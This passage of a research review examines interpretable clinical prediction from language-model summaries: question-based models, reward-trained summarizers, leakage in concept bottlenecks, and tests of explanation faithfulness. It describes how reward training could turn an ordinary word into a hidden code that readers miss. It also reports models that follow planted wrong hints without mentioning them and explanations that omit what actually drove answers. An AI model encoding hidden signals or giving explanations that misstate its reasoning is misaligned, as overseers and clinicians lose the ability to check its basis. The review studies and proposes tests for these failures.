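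The prediction in a summary can also come from another model. *PHO-Agents* first uses RETAIN, the neural network that handles the codes in RASPER, to predict the outcome. It then writes RETAIN's prediction and feature weights into a description of the patient, which several language models discuss to produce an agreed report. Agreement between the report and RETAIN's prediction is weak evidence that either is correct, because the language models' input included that prediction from the start.

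### Fixed questions in place of free text

An older approach to readability uses yes-or-no questions instead of a summary paragraph. An expert writes the questions, a language model answers them from the notes, and a simple model adds up the weighted answers. McInerney and colleagues built CHiLL this way in 2023. The reader can see every input and its weight, as in the additive model that scores snippets of evidence.

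McInerney and colleagues tested CHiLL on intensive-care notes with ten questions about common diagnoses. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.752. Adding two more questions, whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening, raised it to 0.806. The second of these nearly restates the outcome, and is close to the question about risk of death that they warn against. They didn't report the effect of each question separately, but the gain was much smaller for outcomes that the second question doesn't nearly restate, such as readmission (0.614 to 0.626).

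Using readable inputs reduced accuracy somewhat. A conventional language model trained on the full notes reached 0.874 for death, and a linear model that counted 30,000 different words and phrases reached 0.872. CHiLL was more accurate than a word-counting model limited to 100 inputs, which reached 0.787.

Its best results also depend on giving the linear model the language model's confidence in "yes", a number between 0 and 1 that is less readable than a plain yes or no. With plain answers, the AUROC for death drops from 0.806 to 0.719. A doctor knows what it means for a patient to have a chronic illness, but it is harder to say what a confidence of 0.6 means, or what else about the notes might have affected it.

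Visible weights make some errors easy to find. In a test on chest x-ray reports, CHiLL used questions written by a radiologist and correctly predicted pneumonia for one patient. But the weights showed that it had treated consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, as evidence against pneumonia, when it is a typical sign. A free-text summary could mention the consolidation without revealing this error.

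Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) present a method called HACHI in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*. A language model proposes the questions, and a team of clinicians and data scientists reviews them over several rounds. One task was to predict brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head, using at most five questions.

The first model's AUROC of 0.92 was misleadingly high. One of the five questions it used as inputs was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually know only after a scan. Some children had arrived from other hospitals with a scan already done, so their notes contained the answer. The team noticed the problem because "brain bleed" was a named input with a large weight. In a pipeline that converts a paragraph into an embedding, the high AUROC might have been the only clue. The team removed the patients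 with existing diagnoses or scan results, which left 304 of the original 400 cases. A verdict in a summary causes the same problem, except that here the answer came from the notes and not from the summarizer.

Later rounds exposed two more problems. The model gave a positive weight to a normal result on a test of consciousness, as though a normal result raised the risk. It also performed much worse at one hospital (0.71) than at the other (0.93). The team changed how the method selected questions and gave the two hospitals equal weight, and performance at the weaker one rose to 0.80. The final model uses answers to questions about loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal walking. Loss of consciousness has a weight of 1.58, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of brain injury by e^1.58, or about 4.9. Normal walking has a weight of −0.22, so a "yes" multiplies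 the odds by about 0.8.

The final AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for PECARN, the rule that emergency doctors most often use for this decision. A long, unrefined list of factors reached 0.88. In a second task, HACHI used ten questions to predict kidney injury after surgery and reached 0.73, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for an established score. On patients from a later period, the figures were 0.76 and 0.67. All the data came from one academic medical centre, and Feng and colleagues note that no one has yet tested either model on patients as they arrive.

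To avoid weights that puzzle clinicians, the team changed the method to accept a question only if its weight has the direction the language model predicted. A model built this way will look sensible whatever the data contain. It could not have learned the surprising but real association between asthma and survival in pneumonia patients that Lipton describes, so a clinician would have had no chance to notice it and ask about its cause.

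Unlike a free-text summary, answers to fixed questions cannot include an unplanned verdict, and the weight of every input is visible. But they omit anything that nobody thought to ask about. The first kidney model used information about the patient but not the type of operation. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 after the team added the type of operation and more specific questions. *ShifaMind* (2026) describes the same trade-off in models that predict diagnosis codes. Reducing a record to one number per concept discards much of its content, while replacing each number with an embedding keeps more but makes the concept harder to inspect.

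### Plain counts of diagnoses and drugs

The simplest alternative uses no language model. Gao and colleagues grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted how often each appeared in the past year and how often it appeared earlier, which gives 776 numbers per patient. They then used standard methods for tabular data to make predictions from these counts.

These counts did about as well as the summaries. With each patient's earliest eligible visit, the counts had the higher AUROC on five of the eight outcomes and the summaries on three. With the latest visit, the counts had the highest AUROC on four of seven outcomes, the summaries on two and a pretrained model of medical codes on one. Several of these differences were smaller than 0.01, and the averages are nearly identical (0.781 for counts and 0.787 for summaries with the earliest visit). The largest differences were for pancreatic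 cancer, where counts scored 0.917 and summaries 0.861, and for lupus, where counts scored 0.704 and summaries 0.837, though only 2.6% of the patients developed lupus.

Gao and colleagues used SHAP to see what drove the predictions. SHAP divides each prediction among the model's inputs according to how much each one moved it. For heart attacks, the most influential inputs included existing heart disease and prescriptions for beta blockers, which are common heart drugs. For readmission, they included anti-inflammatory drugs, antihistamines and throat preparations. In all four tasks they examined, the top five inputs came from the past year.

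SHAP puts a number on each input's influence, which a free-text summary doesn't do. But it is still a post hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection applies to it. It also doesn't explain why throat preparations should predict readmission. Perhaps they are a sign of a kind of hospital stay that tends to be followed by readmission, but the doctor has to guess, whereas a good summary might have described the stay.

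Count-based models also need many labelled patients. In the experiments by Demirel and colleagues, a count-based model trained on ten patients per class had an average AUROC of 0.594, compared with 0.701 for the interpretive summaries. More data do not help when the counts omit the important fact. For low sodium, the count-based model reached only 0.539 with 2,000 training patients, because it used the number of times a code appeared rather than the sodium values.

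Demirel and colleagues get around this by having a language model write a program that turns the global rubric into a table, with named columns for facts such as recent sodium results and thiazide prescriptions. With all the training patients, this was the most accurate of their methods on laboratory results. With ten training patients per class, it scored only 0.616 across the 15 tasks, since a table contains no interpretation to make up for having so few patients. Each task needs between 147 and 450 columns, so a doctor could look up any one of them in the chart but could not read them all at the bedside.

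## Whether training for accuracy changes what the summary conveys

Most of the summaries described so far come from general-purpose language models that follow an instruction. Some designers also train the summarizer to write summaries that lead to correct predictions. They train on outcomes because researchers already have those records, but nobody has written thousands of ideal summaries for a model to imitate. This training can raise accuracy considerably, but it favors wording that helps the predictor, whether or not it helps a reader.

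### Rewarding the summaries that predict well

Fan and colleagues trained TimeSRL this way. Each training example in the main dataset has twelve measurements a day for 14 days, including time asleep, time at home, steps, phone unlocks and the number of other people's Bluetooth devices nearby. The model predicts the person's answers to two questions about anxiety, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 6. A separate task uses two questions about depression, scored the same way.

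Training repeats four steps, with one small language model, Qwen3-4B, in both roles:

1. The model reads the 14 days of data and writes eight summaries, which differ because it chooses words partly at random.
2. The same model reads each summary on its own and predicts a score from it.
3. A formula turns each prediction into a reward.
4. The software adjusts the model so that summaries and predictions with above-average rewards become more likely, and the others less likely.

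The reward for a predicted score p, when the true score is y, is

r = exp(−(p − y)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1.2.

An exact prediction earns 1. An error of one point earns 0.71, two points 0.25 and three points 0.04. An answer that the software can't read as a score earns nothing.

Suppose someone's true anxiety score is 1, and the model writes four summaries instead of eight. The summaries below are invented. The last column shows each summary's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation, which is how the method compares summaries of the same data.

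| Gist of the summary | Predicted score | Reward | Compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly stable, with one very short night | 1 | 1.00 | +1.31 |
| Steady activity and irregular sleep | 2 | 0.71 | +0.63 |
| Often at home, with several short nights | 4 | 0.04 | −0.92 |
| Isolated, with badly disrupted sleep | 6 | 0.00 | −1.02 |

After this round, the model is more likely to write summaries like the first two. All four might be defensible accounts of the same two weeks, but the calculation doesn't compare them with the data. Fan and colleagues argue that training discourages summaries that omit or distort important context because they are less likely to produce the right score. That should work for errors that make the prediction worse, but a false statement that makes the prediction more accurate is rewarded as much as a true one with the same effect.

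The training also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original Qwen3-4B. The software maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for each piece of text have moved from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fan and colleagues include it to keep the language fluent. Without it, a model could in principle end up writing gibberish that it alone could score correctly.

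Before writing a summary, the model reasons about the data in text. Software deletes this reasoning and passes on only the summary. TimeSRL therefore still meets the bottleneck condition, but the reader doesn't see the reasoning behind what the summary includes. The model could predict mild anxiety while reasoning, then write a summary to match. The examples in Fan and colleagues' paper include reasoning from the second stage but not the first.

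### How much the summary step contributes

Fan and colleagues tested the summary step and the training separately. The table gives the mean absolute error for anxiety, which is the average distance between predicted and true scores. "Untrained" means not trained for this task.

| Model | Predicting directly from the data | Predicting from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.0, untrained | 1.37 | 1.66 |
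| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.19 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 1.34 | 1.24 |

Without training, the summary step made both models less accurate. A capable model's readable summary lost or distorted evidence that the same model could use when given the data directly. With training, the summary step reduced error, but by only 0.10 points on a scale of 0 to 6. Most of the improvement in Qwen3-4B came from training, which cut its error from 2.19 to 1.34 without summaries. Linear regression had an error of 1.35, and the best earlier method without a language model had an error of 1.28. In a second dataset, of college students, the trained model's error was 1.13 without summaries and 1.08 with them.

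Training may have taught the model to write better summaries, but it also changed how the model scores them. Untrained Qwen3-4B gave scores that were much too high in all the examples that Fan and colleagues print. If it does this generally, learning to give lower scores would remove a lot of error even if the summaries stayed exactly the same. To separate the two explanations, the trained model could score the untrained model's summaries, and the untrained model could score the trained model's. Fan and colleagues don't report such a test.

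### Alarming days in an ordinary fortnight

The main example, in which untrained Qwen3-4B predicted an anxiety score of 6 instead of 1, suggests that the summaries changed. The person spent most of the two weeks at home and slept only 2.3 hours on day 9. In its summary, GPT-5.0 emphasized the short nights, the phone checking and the lack of company, and concluded that they suggested "recurrent hyperarousal, avoidance, and social withdrawal". It then predicted a score of 4.

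The trained model's summary also included day 9, but as an outlier. It noted that the person slept longer on days 7 and 14, that changes in activity were brief, and that time at home had returned to its usual level by the end. The model predicted 1. Its summary was about 1,500 words long, compared with about 500 for summaries from models without this training. Fan and colleagues think the shorter summaries reduced the two weeks to the few most worrying events, and that this view of the person then carried over into the second stage.

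A clinician would probably prefer the trained summary here. It dates the bad night and reports the evidence on both sides, so training for accuracy seems to have made the text more informative. But this is a favourable example, because the trained model's prediction is exactly right here and in the paper's two other cases, whereas its average error is more than a point. Fan and colleagues say that a few cases cannot establish a general property, and they leave a systematic study of the summaries' content across the test set to future work.

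Such a study could also examine why all three trained summaries in the printed excerpts use the word "volatility" and treat the worst days as isolated events. This may be a sensible way to organize two weeks of data. The model may also have learned to write "localized volatility" when a low score is likely, and to predict a low score when the phrase appears in a summary. Three excerpts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

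### When useful to the predictor is not useful to the expert

Fan and colleagues say that using one model for both stages makes this joint training possible. But Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues trained a summarizer on a separate predictor's results in ReToP, their system for hospital records, and RASPER uses a similar approach.

They first taught a language model to shorten records by showing it versions made with simple rules, such as keeping only the most recent entries or the abnormal results. They then trained it for accuracy. The model writes eight versions of a patient's record, and the predictor reads each one and gives a probability to the outcome that actually occurred. A formula converts these probabilities into target weights:

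weight of version j = e^(pⱼ/τ) / (sum of e^(p/τ) over all versions),

where pⱼ is the probability from version j and τ controls how strongly the formula favours the best one. If three versions give the true outcome probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and τ is 0.1, their weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. Training then moves the summarizer towards writing each version about that often. A modest advantage in prediction thus becomes a strong preference for one way of describing the patient.

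With Qwen2.5 as the summarizer, this last stage of training raised the AUROC for predicting death at the next hospital visit from 0.65 to 0.70. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues also tested a version built on Llama by having people review the text for 15 patients without knowing which system had written it. Three reviewers judged whether the patient's record supported the text, and one expert judged whether the text included clinical features likely to support a decision.

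| Summarizer | Fully supported by the record | Not supported | Useful features: yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without this training | 60% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Trained to shorten records | 73% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Also trained for accuracy | 71% | 7% | 7% | 47% | 46% |

Accuracy training changed what the text was about but hardly changed how well the record supported it. The expert found useful features in all 15 texts before this stage, but in only 8 of 15 after it. For one patient, the summarizer kept 40 of the 51 laboratory tests in the original record before accuracy training and 34 after it.

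Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues call the surprising features "serendipitous", meaning that they help the predictor although the expert did not expect them. Some may be real warning signs that doctors overlook. Others may be quirks of the data, since only about 2% of the patients died and the test set would have contained roughly 60 deaths. The review doesn't show which are which. Only one expert judged usefulness, and the review included only patients whose outcome the system had predicted correctly. Still, it is direct evidence that a summary can become more useful to a predictor and less useful to a clinician without becoming much less accurate.

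ReToP also has a side channel. The final risk is a weighted average,

α × (risk from the rewritten text) + (1 − α) × (risk from the original record).

Predictions of death were best with α = 1, which uses only the rewritten text. Predictions of readmission and length of stay were best with α = 0, which does not use the rewritten text. A doctor would therefore learn nothing about the basis for those two predictions from reading the text.

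### An ordinary word that marks high-risk patients

Expert reviewers can notice odd facts in a summary. They are much less likely to notice leakage, because it lies in the wording.

Suppose 1,000 patients have summaries that report the same facts, and 200 of these patients die. A reader has no reason to give any patient a risk other than 20%. But all the summaries report that the patient is on a vasopressor, and only 200 of them include the word "currently".

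| Wording | Patients | Deaths | Risk from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "currently on a vasopressor" | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| "on a vasopressor" | 800 | 80 | 10% |

A predictor that has learned this difference reaches an AUROC of 0.75 among these patients, while a reader who treats the phrases as equivalent cannot exceed 0.50. The predictor's estimated risks are also well calibrated, and every sentence in the summaries is true.

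Reward training could produce such a marker without anyone intending it. The records contain details that the summaries omit, such as falling urine output. Suppose the summarizer happens to write "currently" slightly more often for patients whose urine output is falling. The predictor can then get slightly more reward by raising the risk when the word appears. Once it does, summaries of dying patients get more reward if they contain the word, so the summarizer uses it more often for patients with falling urine output. This makes the word a stronger signal, and the predictor learns to rely on it more. The word ends up carrying real evidence from the record, but a doctor would read it as an ordinary adverb.

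The penalty for drifting from the original model would do little to stop this, because it discourages strange language and this code consists of normal language. If the original model would have used "currently" half the time, always using it for one kind of patient adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence. With an illustrative β of 0.04, that lowers the reward by about 0.03. On TimeSRL's scale, correcting an error of one point raises the reward by 0.29.

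Accurate predictions for new groups of people wouldn't rule out a private code either. After training on the college students, TimeSRL predicted anxiety in the other study with an average error of 1.29, nearly as low as the 1.24 it achieved when trained on data from that study. The two studies used different devices, so the summaries probably capture something general about behaviour. But the same trained model wrote and read the summaries in both studies, so any private code it had learned would have carried over.

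Information theory gives leakage a size. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it for models that predict from named concepts as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the outcome, c is the set of yes-or-no values for the concepts, and ĉ is the set of probabilities the model passes on. H is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits. The formula measures how much the probabilities reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values.

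For a summary, c is the reader's understanding and ĉ is the exact text. In the invented example, giving every patient a 20% risk leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per patient. Knowing whether the word "currently" appears reduces this to 0.57 bits, so the leakage is 0.15 bits, about a fifth of the reader's uncertainty.

### What happened with named concepts

Researchers first studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, such as the one that grades knee x-rays from ten named features. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the concept values in these models carried information beyond the concepts they were meant to represent. They suspected joint training, in which the model learns the concepts and the final task together, because it rewards encoding any information that helps with the task in the concept values. They suggested training the concept stage without reference to the task.

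Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this remedy was not enough. They removed every 4 and every 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a model to give the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. They trained a second model to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The correct answer to both concept questions was "no" for every image, so the second model should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. The probabilities were not all zero, and an image that looked slightly more like a 4 got a slightly higher number, so these small differences contained information about which digit it was.

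Joint training can cause far more information to leak. In another experiment, the outcome depended on three independent yes-or-no facts and was positive when at least two were true. The model had values for only two of the facts. Someone who knew both perfectly could reach an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its values for those two facts also contained information about the third. TimeSRL's training is more like this experiment than the digit experiment, since the same reward shapes both of its stages.

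The obvious response is to pass on only a yes or no, which removes the small differences that revealed the digits but usually lowers accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) credits Havasi and colleagues with proposing this design in 2022. Some unintended information may still get through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, could together capture more about simple images than one might expect.

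Almudévar and colleagues think the underlying mistake is in what these models learn to do. Training requires each concept value to contain all the information about its concept. Nothing requires it to contain only that information, so in the worst case a single value could encode the entire input. A true bottleneck in their sense would satisfy

I(Z; X | C) = 0,

meaning that once someone knows the concept C, its internal value Z reveals nothing more about the input X. They add a term to the training that pushes each value towards this condition.

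This is stricter than the bottleneck condition for summaries. TimeSRL meets that condition, but nothing in its training limits the summary to what a reader would understand from it. A designer could not simply add the same term, because free text has no list of correct concept values to serve as C.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses its concepts' meanings either. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in some recent image classifiers with random strings of letters, and the classifiers were still more than 85% accurate on a set of 100 image categories. Both stages of those models were linear, so they could be combined into a single step, which made the concepts redundant. Language models don't have this flaw, but a designer who cites TimeSRL's low error as proof that its summaries convey the right ideas would be making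 the same kind of inference.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage can be benign if the model still improves when people correct its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga reasons that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that must recognize reptiles without a concept for scales, for example, has to convey that information some other way or be wrong. He also complains that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without defining the word.

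This defence is fair for a classifier whose vocabulary was fixed in advance, but weaker for written summaries, which can mention the scales. Even when leakage improves accuracy, it makes the claim that readers learn from the summary what determined the prediction less true.

### Whether text is leakage-free by construction

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for text in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. In their system, an existing vision-language model writes several captions for each image, software removes the category names, and a separate text classifier identifies the image's category from the captions alone. They call the design "leakage-free" by construction. The system closely resembles the clinical pipeline, but it classifies photographs of birds and flowers instead of patients.

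The design rules out a side channel because the classifier never receives the image, whether or not anyone trains the summarizer. But leakage occurs through the text itself, so ruling out other channels doesn't prevent it.

Their best argument is that they also leave the captioning model frozen, never adjusting it to suit the classifier. The feedback that made "currently" a marker then cannot start, because the classifier's results never reach the captioning model. The argument fails for a captioning model trained by reward, because that training is designed to send those results back to it.

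Even a frozen summarizer can leak information by accident, because it reads the whole record before it writes and its phrasing may vary with what it has read. It might write longer sentences about complicated patients, or use "remains" more often for people who have been in hospital for weeks. A predictor trained on thousands of summaries can learn these patterns, much as the second model learned from the faint resemblance to a 4. Record2Vec combines a frozen summarizer with a trained predictor, so it can leak this way. The leakage may well be small, and training can't push the summarizer to leak more because the summarizer is frozen.

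They also argue that text consists of separate words, which can't carry the fine gradations of a probability such as 0.0137. This limits leakage, but a long text can still encode a coarser score. If a summary has ten places where either of two wordings would do equally well, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions with the same meaning. A code for a score from 0 to 6 needs only seven. Training a summarizer by reward can reinforce the systematic use of such a code, while a frozen summarizer gets no such reinforcement.

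Removing category names prevents the captions from stating the answer. The clinical equivalent would be to delete phrases such as "high risk of death". With a frozen summarizer, this filter removes the verdicts whose wording the designer anticipated. If the designer applied the same filter during reward training, the summarizer would get higher rewards for using substitutes that the filter missed. These might be words like "guarded" or "complex" at first, and later a word with no medical meaning.

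Cagliyan and colleagues don't measure leakage. To test whether the captions matter, they mainly add a phrase typical of the correct category and run the classifier again. This raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5% on the bird species that the classifier most often got wrong. But they had chosen the phrases partly by how much the classifier's output fell when they deleted them, so the test was likely to succeed. Adding "currently" to a summary would raise the predicted risk of death in the same way. The test shows that the classifier responds to the text, but not that it responds to the text's meaning. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the design "leakage-resistant", which is a better description.

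Neither Fan and colleagues nor Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues report measuring leakage in their summaries, so the amount is unknown. Both systems use the kind of training most likely to produce leakage.

Work on images offers a possible test. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a model's accuracy when it uses its own concept values with its accuracy when it receives the correct ones. Correct values should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something in its own values besides their meaning, which is called leakage. In this test, an older model leaked strongly, and the paper's new model showed no sign of leakage.

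Summaries have no correct version to substitute, but researchers could approximate one by reducing each summary to a checklist of the facts it reports. They could then train one predictor on the checklists and another on the original text, and compare the two on new patients. In the invented example, the checklists would give an AUROC of 0.50 and the text 0.75. With real summaries, part of the gap would come from facts that the checklist had missed, so the gap would be an upper estimate of what the wording adds. Rewriting the summaries in different words would be a more direct check, because it should remove a marker such as "currently".

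## Whether the prediction follows the meaning of the summary

Reading a summary can't show whether the predictor responded to the fact that lactate rose or only to the word "lactate". To find out, someone has to edit the summary or the record, run the predictor again and measure how the prediction changes.

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better unit for that movement than percentage points. They are the total z that a logistic regression computes before converting it to a probability. A fall in risk from 32% to 22% is five times as large in percentage points as a fall from 5% to 3%, but each cuts the odds by about 40%, which is a change of about −0.5 in log-odds.

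### Changing the summary and the record

Suppose a researcher edits the invented patient's summary in six ways. These results are also invented.

| Edit to the summary | Predicted risk | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0 |
| Same facts in different words | 33% | +0.05 |
| Creatinine "stayed at 1.1" instead of rising to 1.9 | 26% | −0.29 |
| Lactate "fell from 3.4 to 2.0" instead of rising | 31% | −0.05 |
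| Creatinine sentence deleted | 30% | −0.09 |
| Lactate sentence deleted | 29% | −0.14 |
| Both sentences deleted | 18% | −0.76 |

Paraphrasing the summary should not change the predicted risk. The small change of 0.05 gives a rough idea of how much wording alone affects this predictor, although a careful researcher would try many paraphrases. A large change would suggest leakage. But a predictor can pass this check without using the summary's meaning. One that only counted the laboratory tests mentioned in the summary would return the same risk for every paraphrase.

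A more direct test of meaning is to change one fact in the summary and check whether the predicted risk rises or falls as it should. The verb has to change along with the number, or the sentence contradicts itself. Changing the summary so that creatinine stays normal lowers the risk, as a doctor would expect. Reversing the lactate trend changes the risk no more than a paraphrase does, while deleting the lactate sentence changes it more. This predictor seems to respond more to the mention of lactate than to whether lactate rose or fell.

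The researcher has to know in advance which way the prediction should move, which is sometimes hard. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a predictor that had learned the real association between asthma and survival would fail the check. The edit also has to be realistic. When a system that matches patients to clinical trials gives its reasons for rejecting a patient, researchers can edit the chart to remove those reasons and run the system again. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) has a second language model check each edited chart before the rerun. The edit must deal with the stated reasons, leave other relevant facts alone, create no new obstacle and make clinical sense.

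Deleting a sentence shows whether the prediction changes without it, but a small change doesn't mean the predictor hardly uses the sentence. In the table, deleting either sentence alone has little effect, but deleting both has more than three times the combined effect of the separate deletions. Either sentence is enough to indicate a seriously ill patient, so the prediction changes little when only one is removed. Deletion can also add information. If the predictor has learned that summaries usually mention creatinine only when it is abnormal, it may treat a missing creatinine sentence as evidence of a normal result.

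Swapping two patients' summaries tests whether information reaches the predictor through a side channel. Suppose the predictor also receives each patient's table of measurements, and a second patient has a predicted risk of 8%. Giving the invented patient the second patient's summary, but keeping the invented patient's own measurements, lowers the risk only from 32% to 24%, a change of −0.40 in log-odds. The reverse test, like Debot and Marra's, keeps the invented patient's summary and substitutes the second patient's measurements. This lowers the risk to 11%, a change of −1.34, so most of the difference between the patients reaches the predictor through the measurements.

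Under the bottleneck condition, the exchange would lower the risk all the way to 8%. Even that result would not rule out leakage, because a code word moves with the summary that contains it. When there is a side channel, these tests also pair summaries with measurements that contradict them, and a predictor may behave oddly on combinations absent from its training data.

All these edits bypass the summarizer. A researcher can include it by changing creatinine in the record and generating a new summary. Suppose the risk then falls to 21%, a change of −0.57, whereas making the same change by hand in the summary gave only −0.29. The extra fall must come from other differences in the new text. The summarizer may have put the recovery in blood pressure first, or used a word it tends to use for healthier patients. It may also have varied its text at random, so the researcher would need to compare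 several summaries of each version of the record.

### Removing evidence from medical questions

Most medical studies of this kind test language models that answer exam questions and explain their answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models explained each answer in up to five steps, and each step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

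The researchers removed evidence from the question, though they describe this as removing a reasoning step. That makes the experiment more like deleting a sentence from a patient's summary.

The 10% probably understates how much the models used the evidence. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which can stay the same even when a model becomes much less confident in it. If removing a passage lowers a model's confidence from 95% to 60%, the log-odds fall by 2.5, but the model still picks the same letter and the removal counts as having no effect. Exam questions also tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they removed only one passage at a time.

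They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful. But ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers to correct, Gemini 11 and Claude 14. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points for all three models, and the difference between the two rates was clearly distinguishable from zero only for ChatGPT.

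The same study tested two kinds of irrelevant influence. In one experiment, the models first saw three solved examples in which the correct answer was always B. This had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of the questions that followed. In the other experiment, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models followed it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the wrong-hint cases, but followed it about as often as the others did.

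These results matter for a summarizer because hospital records can contain hints too, such as an early diagnosis that staff later ruled out. If that diagnosis affects which facts the summarizer includes but the summary leaves it out, the doctor will see the facts but not why they were chosen.

Five doctors and ten laypeople rated the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from a Reddit forum. The doctors saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the doctors found them more accurate and complete. None of these ratings measures whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer.

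### Comparing what a model cites with what changes its answer

A model can cite evidence that made no difference, and it can also leave out evidence that did. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that detects both:

1. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs.
2. It rewrites the question so that nobody can work out one of those concepts, and leaves the rest alone.
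3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. The researchers measure each concept's effect, which is how far its removal shifts the distribution of answers.
5. They also measure how often the explanations present that concept as an influence.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations mention them. A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and a score near 0 means how often a concept is mentioned has little relation to its effect. Because each question has only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions. Asking 50 times reveals gradual shifts that a single answer would miss.

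On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty is large (the 90% interval for Claude is 0.01 to 0.59), so the ranking of the models means little. The scores still suggest that the explanations were only loosely related to what influenced the answers.

One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses further fluids and hospital meals. It asks for the best long-term treatment. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

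| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read these explanations would study the vital signs and the refusal of treatment, but would have no reason to ask why the patient's mental status had the largest effect of any concept, because the explanations never mentioned it. Matton and colleagues removed clinical concepts instead of changing them, because it is hard to judge how much a small change in a medical value matters. They acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several concepts together.

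### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) built a simpler version of this test for clinical decision support. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the cited concepts.

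They then compared this rate with three things that people often take as signs of reliability, and all three were misleading:

- Accuracy: deletions changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21%) than when it had been wrong (40%).
- Consistency: the more often a model repeated the same answer, the less often deletions changed it, with a correlation of −0.47.
- Consensus: two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts.

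Bolla and colleagues suggest that correct, repeatable answers often come from shortcuts that the models later justify with plausible clinical language. Redundant evidence would produce the same pattern, because if four clues in an easy question all point to the right diagnosis, losing one won't change the answer. Deletions did change answers more often on harder questions.

The deletion score also counts answers that would have changed anyway. One model, OpenBioLLM, repeated its answer in only 73% of runs when the question was unchanged. If its answers varied as much in the deletion runs, at least a quarter of them could have changed with nothing deleted. It scored 28% on the deletion test. Wrong answers are probably also less stable than correct ones, which would raise their score without making their explanations more faithful.

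The consensus result has a similar problem. When the researchers asked the same model the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited on different runs overlapped by only 3% to 14%. The 8.8% overlap between two different models is within that range. Such low overlap may reflect varied wording or an arbitrary choice among many relevant concepts.

The study also tested paraphrases, and the models kept their original answer for 49% to 90% of them. In the printed example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer after a paraphrase whose clinical content the researchers describe as identical. But the printed excerpt of that paraphrase replaces the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features". If the full paraphrase also omits those details, the change in answer may have been justified. Using this test on summaries would require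 checking that the paraphrases keep the facts.

Accuracy, consistency and consensus can't establish faithfulness because they don't measure it. The study gives much weaker support to the further claim that higher scores on these measures indicate lower faithfulness.

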